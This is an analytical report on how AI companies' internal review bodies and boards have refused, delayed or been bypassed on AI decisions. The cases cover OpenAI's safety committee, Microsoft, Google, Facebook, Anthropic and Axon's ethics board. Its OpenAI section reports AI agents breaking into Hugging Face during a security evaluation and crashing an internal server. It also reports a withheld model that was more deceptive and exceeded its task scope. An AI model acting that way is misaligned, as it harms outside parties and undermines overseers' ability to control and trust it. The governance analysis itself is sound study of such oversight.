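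The lack of pushback is hard to interpret, because management may respect the committee or the delays may have been too short to matter much. Kolter also had a reason to describe the relationship as good, since OpenAI was a defendant. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. That board was a staff body, separate from Kolter's committee.

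### Who made the decisions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain attributes the decisions made before the break-in to employees, not to OpenAI's safety committee. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

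The group could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier problems. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. An investigation can improve later decisions, but the committee's power to halt releases was of no use here because no release was involved.

In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A second pause followed in September. The Guardian reported on the 27th that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models as reports of agents going rogue mounted.

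These pauses matter because they changed training decisions, which committees rarely seem to influence in time. OpenAI announced the August pause as a company decision and tied it to its security requirements. Its own tests and the public reaction to the break-in both gave management a reason to pause. The published accounts describe no role for the committee in either pause.

On 28 September, a day after the Guardian's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

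Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the fuller explanation for scrapping the model to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credits OpenAI for it, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

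The public explanation therefore came from a staff member and rested on her team's tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) likewise describes the decision as the company's own choice. Outside pressure may have contributed, since Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) notes that the decision followed weeks of fierce criticism. The pause seems to have been short, as the research group Epoch AI was already reporting results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November.

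The committee may still have been involved. Its proceedings are confidential, and the two delays that Kolter described in May became public only because a court case required his testimony. The committee could have asked for a delay in September without the public knowing. Staff may also have decided not to submit the model because they knew the committee could block it, which would count as constraint. The public evidence shows only that OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to sell and gave its own staff's test results as the reason.

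On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

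OpenAI made the decision to dismiss the researchers, and nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. The dismissals still matter to the committee because its members are part-time directors who depend on employees to tell them when a test has gone badly. If researchers now think that raising concerns could get them fired, the committee will hear less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

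On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier. If California wins, the case will show that OpenAI's safeguards were too weak, but it may not show whether the committee failed to act or never received the information it needed.

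### Not For Private Gain's assessment

In September 2026, before the dismissals and the lawsuit, Not For Private Gain assessed whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the two states. Of 20 commitments, it found that OpenAI was clearly meeting five, including the committee's power to halt releases. For that finding, it relied on Kolter's testimony. It presumed compliance with eight more, often because it had found no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially not met: the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. It rated one as partly met and could not yet judge the other three.

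In its most practical criticism, the group said it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, though the nonprofit has hired people to give out grants. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy organisation Encode who co-wrote the assessment, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A committee without its own staff has to rely on the company's tests and summaries.

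The nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, seems to see its role more narrowly than the states do. He testified in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to exclude the committee's oversight.

Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors still sat on the company's board when the group published its assessment. The agreement gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors OpenAI appointed in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. By the group's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

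OpenAI had accepted part of the criticism before the assessment appeared. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, dated from April 2025 and did not specify safeguards for models with critical abilities. On 18 August, after the break-in, OpenAI announced it would add safeguards and update the policy. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but said the company should have done it before a serious incident.

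The group is critical of OpenAI and relied on public documents, so some of the gaps it lists may only be gaps in disclosure. It called on OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right, the dates and reasons for each delay, and details of the committee's staff and budget. With this information, an outsider could judge whether the two formal delays went beyond what management would have done anyway.

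### Laws that require a framework but no committee

Newer laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to publish and follow a safety policy, but let them decide who approves a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and fines them up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade site The Paypers. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for managing and overseeing serious risks. A board committee could take on the oversight, but the code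 does not require an ethics committee that can refuse a project.

Because these laws make a company's promises enforceable, they also give it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain found the new framework weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The older policy covers models that only employees use, while the new one applies largely to models OpenAI deploys externally. The older policy also makes an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The new framework, which is the one California can enforce, does not give the group this responsibility.

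## Internal review that firms set up themselves: documented refusals, delays and bypasses

Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Anthropic voluntarily set up internal reviews of their AI or research. Google and Microsoft have refused some customers on their reviewers' advice. But the costliest decisions to hold a system back seem to have come from executives. At least twice, a firm put a new system in front of users without its reviewers' approval.

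### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's first review body, Aether, was a committee of staff from across the company that advised senior management. Eric Horvitz, one of its leaders, said in 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its recommendations, the news site GeekWire reported. He did not name the customers or the sums. In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which runs the company's Sensitive Uses process.

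Microsoft's entry in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines sensitive uses as those that could significantly affect people or society, for example people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must notify the office of such a use and take extra steps before going ahead. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, both internal teams and staff who deal with customers use the sensitive-use criteria to find cases that need more scrutiny. The process therefore depends on people to report projects or sales that they want to go ahead, much as China's re-review depends on a firm's committee to list its own projects.

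Microsoft's first transparency report on responsible AI, from May 2024, records over 900 submissions for internal review since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. These figures show that teams consult the reviewers, but not how many projects the reviewers changed or refused.

Microsoft's best-known refusal was to a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras. Microsoft turned it down because it considered this use "premature", according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Microsoft says the Sensitive Uses review helped form its view that face recognition needed public debate and new laws. Brad Smith, the company's president, disclosed the refusal in April 2019. He said the system would have led police to stop innocent women and minorities too often because its training data was mostly pictures of white men, Reuters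 reported.

Microsoft did turn away a paying customer, but it could easily afford to lose one police department. The refusal also gave the company an example to use in its campaign for a law on face recognition. Smith does not make clear whether the reviewers made the decision or advised the executives who did.

Other reviews restricted a product instead of stopping it. Microsoft had developed software that could imitate a person's voice from recordings, which could help people who had lost their speech but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Microsoft's head of responsible AI told Reuters in 2021 that, after an internal review, the company sold the software only to customers it had approved and required the speaker's consent. Microsoft gave up some customers as a result.

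A more recent Microsoft case study describes how a team took a memory feature through the Sensitive Uses review and then deployed it. Two cases published with it, about a web-browsing feature for Copilot and a small model that operates a computer, also ended in a release. A company choosing examples for a transparency report has little reason to include a product that reviewers delayed for a year, or one they approved too quickly.

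### The joint board with OpenAI and the test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. The companies agreed that models reaching certain levels of capability had to go to the board before their first release or before either company built them into a product. Microsoft told the British government that it had created the process well before any regulation required one, and that the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4.

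In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version on some Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there, then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

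The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. If its account, as summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, is right, Microsoft went ahead with the test knowing that its partner OpenAI had advised against it.

The evidence for this bypass is better than for most refusals, because a former insider described it and the company confirmed the main fact against its own interest. The case also shows why it matters what counts as a release. A product team may regard a small trial as a way to gather information before a launch, but users in the trial face the same risks as later customers, and the later approval could not protect those who had already used the system.

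The joint board belonged to both companies, so neither could have dismissed it alone. But Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, and nothing technical seems to have prevented it from connecting them.

### Google's reviews under its AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Staff specialists reviewed products and deals against the principles and sent the hardest cases to a council of senior executives.

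That December, Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews. It also said it would not yet sell general-purpose face recognition to its cloud customers, because it first wanted to work through the technical and policy questions. Competitors already sold such products, so this is a documented case of a company holding one back, although the reasons come from Google's own account. In 2019 Google offered a much narrower service that recognised only celebrities, after an outside consultancy had assessed the effects on human rights.

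The clearest decision by a Google committee was to reject an AI lending project. In 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud division to help it use AI to decide who should get a loan. The division's ethics committee voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past loans could repeat discrimination by race and gender, Google staff told Reuters in 2021. The committee had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year. It now ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

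Google expected this market to become worth billions of dollars a year, according to the same report, so the refusal meant giving up substantial potential revenue. The committee also made a general rule so that its members would not have to argue with the sales team about each new customer. In a second decision, Google's executive council held back new features for reading emotions from faces because people in different cultures express feelings differently.

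Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' ethics chiefs, who had reason to present their committees as effective. But its account includes the type of customer, the vote and the resulting rule, which is more than most companies disclose. A disappointed customer or salesperson could have contradicted these details.

Other Google decisions are harder to interpret because commercial reasons may also explain them. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. It may therefore have been unlikely to win the contract anyway.

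DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, had its own review committee. Before deciding to release its protein model AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, security and ethics. It then released the model, and it is unclear from DeepMind's account what the company would have done without the committee.

### Google's chatbots and the rewritten principles

Google had a conversational AI system years before ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the system's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public, but executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and started a rival company. Google probably lost an early lead in a huge market because of its caution, though executives also worried about the company's reputation and may not have foreseen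 how popular chatbots would be.

Google's refusal to release a chatbot to the public ended after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. According to the New York Times, two employees who reviewed AI products for Google tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. The newspaper reported that Jen Gennai, who directed the group responsible for the review, removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks.

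Gennai disputed part of this. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard should go ahead, because Google was launching it as an experiment. Even on her account, then, the reviewers had no veto over the launch. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google limited access to Bard at first, and said the internal debates were one reason.

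Management could also change the standards reviewers applied. In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. The new principles call for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, attributed the change partly to global competition for leadership in AI.

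Under the old principles, a reviewer who wanted to refuse a surveillance contract only had to show that the project fell into a forbidden category. She now has to persuade colleagues who know the product's expected revenue that its harms outweigh its benefits. A firm that writes its own principles can therefore weaken its reviewers by changing those principles, without dismissing anyone.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

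Google also reviewed what its researchers could publish. Its most disputed refusal concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, wrote in 2020 with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned that large language models, which Google was building, consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text that readers may mistake for a sign of understanding.

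Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper to an academic conference when a manager told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

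Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had entered internal review only a day before its deadline, instead of two weeks before, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The omission would be an ordinary academic objection, which conference reviewers could have raised. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

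"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it, so Google did not suppress its argument. But the company lost a prominent internal critic, and others could see what might happen to them in a similar dispute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an additional review for papers on "sensitive topics". It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race. A manager also asked researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. These findings make it less likely that the dispute over Gebru's paper was an isolated one about a missed deadline.

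Google's refusal was not a constraint under the definition used for training and release decisions. It did not affect the language models, but it restricted research that might have led someone to change them. This fits the theory of capture, since a critical paper threatens the firm's reputation and brings in no revenue, so reviewers who answer to management have little to lose by refusing it. Counting refused papers and products together could make such a company look strict.

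### Facebook's research review

Facebook set up its research review after the 2014 controversy over its experiment with users' emotions. That October its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced that research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal subjects would need an enhanced review before it began. The review panel included senior researchers and staff from engineering, law, privacy and policy. Training for new engineers would also cover research ethics.

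According to a 2016 law review article by Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, a Facebook manager with expertise in the field read each proposal first and could approve straightforward ones. More sensitive proposals went to a group of employees from different departments, who considered the benefits to society and to Facebook, the possible harms, whether users would expect such research, and how well the researchers protected users' data.

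Researchers needed approval before they started, so this design avoided the late reviews that ethics staff at other companies complained about. The criterion about users' expectations addressed the main objection to the 2014 study, that Facebook had not asked its users. But all the reviewers worked for Facebook, and a project's benefit to the company counted in its favour.

There is no public count of the proposals the group changed or refused, and the main description comes from two employees. The record therefore supports only the claim that the group was consulted. The review also concerned research studies. A product team testing a new news feed ranking to increase use of the site might have affected people just as much without calling its work research.

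In October 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen had released internal studies of harm to teenagers, the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had slowed some product launches for "reputational reviews". Staff examined how critics might attack a product and whether it could harm children. Public criticism had prompted the delays, which probably changed some release decisions.

### Anthropic's trust and scaling policy

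Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given outsiders more formal power. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the other three seats through their 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors.

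The Trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break tied votes. The chief executive would therefore have decided any vote that split the Trust's three directors against the other three. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders also helped choose the first trustees.

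Appointing directors is a slow way to stop a model. Decisions about particular systems fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Under the current policy, Anthropic writes risk reports. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

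A report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risks other companies' systems already pose. An outside check is sensible here because every competitor could use the same argument. However, the policy allows Anthropic to proceed on that argument if both approve.

In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These changes address the problem of a committee that sees only what management chooses to provide. There is no public example of the Trust using them to change a training or release decision.

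Sharma, who sits on an international standards committee for AI, points out that the filing does not settle what happens if management, the board and the Trust disagree. Outside shareholders also have little power to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they must have held at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

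### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other measures as first steps towards rules he wanted for the whole industry.

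Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were good enough. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that another model was ready for employees, but the company limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The measures affected training, release and internal use, and few other cases affected all three.

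*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the higher standard for training. The passage doesn't mention the Trust, the board or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Executives probably made the decision, since the scaling policy gives the final judgement on most plans to the chief executive and that officer. The Trust may have encouraged it in private, but nothing published shows that it did.

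It is also uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Yet investors did not seem worried, as the company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise.

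Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the remaining effect and estimated that the pre-training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is a slight underestimate. On these figures, each week of delay in the training run postpones those capabilities by less than half a day.

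The same group expected more from another of Anthropic's measures. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

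These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer pause, though it called Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction. Its estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If six weeks of work prevent someone from stealing the model, or make it less likely to deceive its users, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

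It is also hard to know what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would probably lead an insider to blow the whistle. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the delay seems to go beyond what the company had told investors a month earlier.

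### Comparing committee decisions with executive decisions

The levels in the table measure only what the review body achieved. They run from 1, where a committee exists, to 5, where its refusal holds despite a serious cost to the firm.

| Case | Who decided | Formal power of the reviewers | Cost to the firm | Is the firm the source? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft refuses police face recognition | The company, after a review | Unclear whether binding | One customer | Yes | 4, if the review was decisive |
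| Microsoft restricts voice software | The company, after a review | Could set conditions | Some customers | Yes | 3 |
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India | Microsoft | Joint board was to review models before release | None, as the test went ahead | No, but Microsoft confirmed it | Bypassed |
| Google refuses lending projects | Cloud ethics committee | Could turn down deals | A potentially large market | Yes, through interviews | 4, arguably 5 |
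| Google holds back its early chatbot | Executives | No committee decision known | An early lead | No | None shown |
| Google launches Bard | The company, despite two reviewers | Advice only | None, as the launch went ahead | No, and Google disputes part | 2 |
| Facebook reviews research | Managers and an internal group | Approval before research | Unknown | Yes | 2 |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | Probably executives | Trust approval in limited cases | At least six weeks | Yes | None shown |

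Google's lending decision is the best evidence that a voluntary committee can refuse work its firm wants. The committee's members voted, the refusal covered a whole market, and management let it stand at least until Reuters reported on it a year later. But Google's cloud division had many other customers, and it could take on lending work whenever it changed the rule. None of the committees described here is known to have stopped a company's most important model.

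Executives have made the more expensive decisions, perhaps because only they can. A chief executive can cancel a training run, reassign a hundred engineers and explain the loss to investors, while a committee member can usually do none of these things. OpenAI also publicly presented its pauses in 2026 as company decisions. But executives can also reverse their decisions to stop, and Google's early caution about chatbots ended soon after a rival launched one.

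After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Sharma proposes rules to make a pause depend less on one person's judgement. A company would specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and would record the reasons for any override before the release. He would also have the finance director calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, so that reviewers don't learn during a dispute that stopping would cause a financial crisis.

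Anthropic will soon have to make such a decision. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. He has not said who will judge that progress, or published the standard they will use. If Anthropic let the Trust decide and published the reasons, outsiders could tell whether a body other than management had kept a training run on hold.

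## Boards and teams that were dissolved

A firm that sets up its own reviewers can also disband them or drive them to quit. Since 2018, Axon, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each disbanded or lost an ethics board or a team working on ethics or safety. Axon's board is the best documented, because its members published reports while they served and most of them publicly explained why they resigned.

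### How Axon's board worked

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up a board to advise it on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

In 2019 Axon's board had eleven outside members, including technologists, lawyers and people with police experience. Axon picked the first members. They suggested later members, whom the board ratified. Axon had also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, and an open letter criticised the board's composition and working principles.

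Axon paid board members up to $15,000 a year: $5,000 for serving and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also gave $20,000 towards the cost of staffing the board to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school whose director, Barry Friedman, was a board member. Axon therefore controlled the budget, but university employees drafted the agendas.

Axon's ethics board had good access to information. Members sent detailed questions to engineers and product managers, and the 2019 report says Axon never refused a request. At first, Axon's presentations left members little time in meetings to discuss the products, so Axon began sending briefings in advance. Employees could take ethical concerns directly to a designated board member.

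In return, members signed limited confidentiality agreements. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not products that Axon dropped. If Axon abandoned a product because of the board's advice, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### The advice on face recognition

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, and evidence of benefits. It also thought no city or state should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. If the technology met the first two standards, the board would reconsider whether any use on body cameras was justifiable.

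Axon followed a narrower version of this advice. The board had asked it to commit to not developing any face matching products, including for its online evidence storage. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that Axon would not sell them on body cameras "at this time", according to Complex. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Axon could still sell them later and called for a state law. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* later described Axon's promise more generously, as an agreement not to proceed with development.

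It is unclear how much the board influenced Axon's decision. Smith had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, so the promise required little change from Axon in 2019. But a public promise is harder to abandon than a remark to investors, and Smith may already have been listening to the board when he made that remark, since it had first met in April 2018.

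The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool that collected social media data and with the company's support for laws on number-plate readers. The members were judging their own work, but they were resigning in protest and had little reason to flatter Axon.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could attach to drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was to replace guns when approaching an armed person would endanger officers. Police often shoot in these situations because a Taser reaches at most 25 feet.

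The board then designed a pilot programme in which a human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and police policy. The local legislature would also have to authorise the programme. Axon agreed to fund a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use more force. The evidence was mixed, but one study found that force of all kinds rose by 10 per cent after Chicago officers received Tasers.

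In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this pilot. The four supporters noted that US police had shot and killed over a thousand people in the past year and thought drones could save some lives. The majority took this benefit seriously but did not trust the police to follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another, so Axon could not be sure who would use the weapon.

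Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones anyway. It presented them as an answer to school shootings, days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use. Members thought it impractical, partly because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working. They also objected to the cameras Axon wanted to install in schools.

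Axon told the board shortly before the announcement. Friedman, by then its chair, told The Markup that he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it. Members had accepted that Axon might reject their advice, and had designed the safeguards partly for that case, but they had not expected Axon to announce a completely different use without asking them.

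On 6 June, nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned. (Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, as it did in 2019.) Axon paused the Taser drone project. Smith had said the week before that he was going ahead with it, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

The former members could explain their vote only because Axon had already publicised the drones. If the company had developed them quietly, members could have resigned, but their confidentiality agreements would have barred them from saying why.

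### What Axon did after the board had gone

Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. The Markup reported a year later that an Axon executive led the council and that the company had removed the old board's reports from its website. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council consists of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Some have experience of being policed, including one who wrote a successful bill on inmate treatment programmes while he was in prison. But the council reviews only "a limited number" of early-stage products a year. Axon has published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

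Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale. The pause may have delayed such a product, but Axon had planned only to have a working proof of concept by 2023.

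The promise on face recognition lasted longer, until December 2025, when Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on body cameras. According to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado, the software looked for about 7,000 people: 6,341 whom police had flagged, for example as violent or armed, and 724 with serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight. They did not learn of any matches, which trained staff examined later at the station.

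In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that the trial was research, "not a launch". Axon had continued laboratory research during the pause. Smith presented the pause as Axon's own decision and did not mention the board that had recommended it. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council but did not say whether the council had supported the trial.

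Axon may have broken with the 2019 advice, depending on how one reads it. The board never asked for a permanent ban, and a small trial with human review is a reasonable way to measure accuracy and benefits. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman told the Associated Press that he wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations, and that police and vendors should not make such decisions alone.

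Edmonton's public process was also limited. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the city's police commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day the trial was announced. She said the police had not obtained approval, and they replied that they did not need it. During the trial, a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026. The police were due to report on the trial before going further.

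Axon's promise lasted about six and a half years, and for more than half of that time the board was gone. It outlasted California's ban on face recognition on police body cameras, which took effect in January 2020 and expired three years later. Axon may have kept its promise mainly because the technology was still poor or unpopular. By 2025, nobody from the old board was there to judge whether Axon had met the conditions, so Smith could decide for himself.

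Biometric Update quoted a critic of the trial who called it "baffling" for Edmonton to test what Axon's own experts had warned against. Critics can still use advisers' published advice to judge a firm after the advisers leave, but the firm doesn't have to respond.

### Google's council of nine days

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council never held a meeting. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to advise on difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness. Google chose the eight members, who included academics, a former US diplomat and the heads of a drone company and a conservative think tank. It planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

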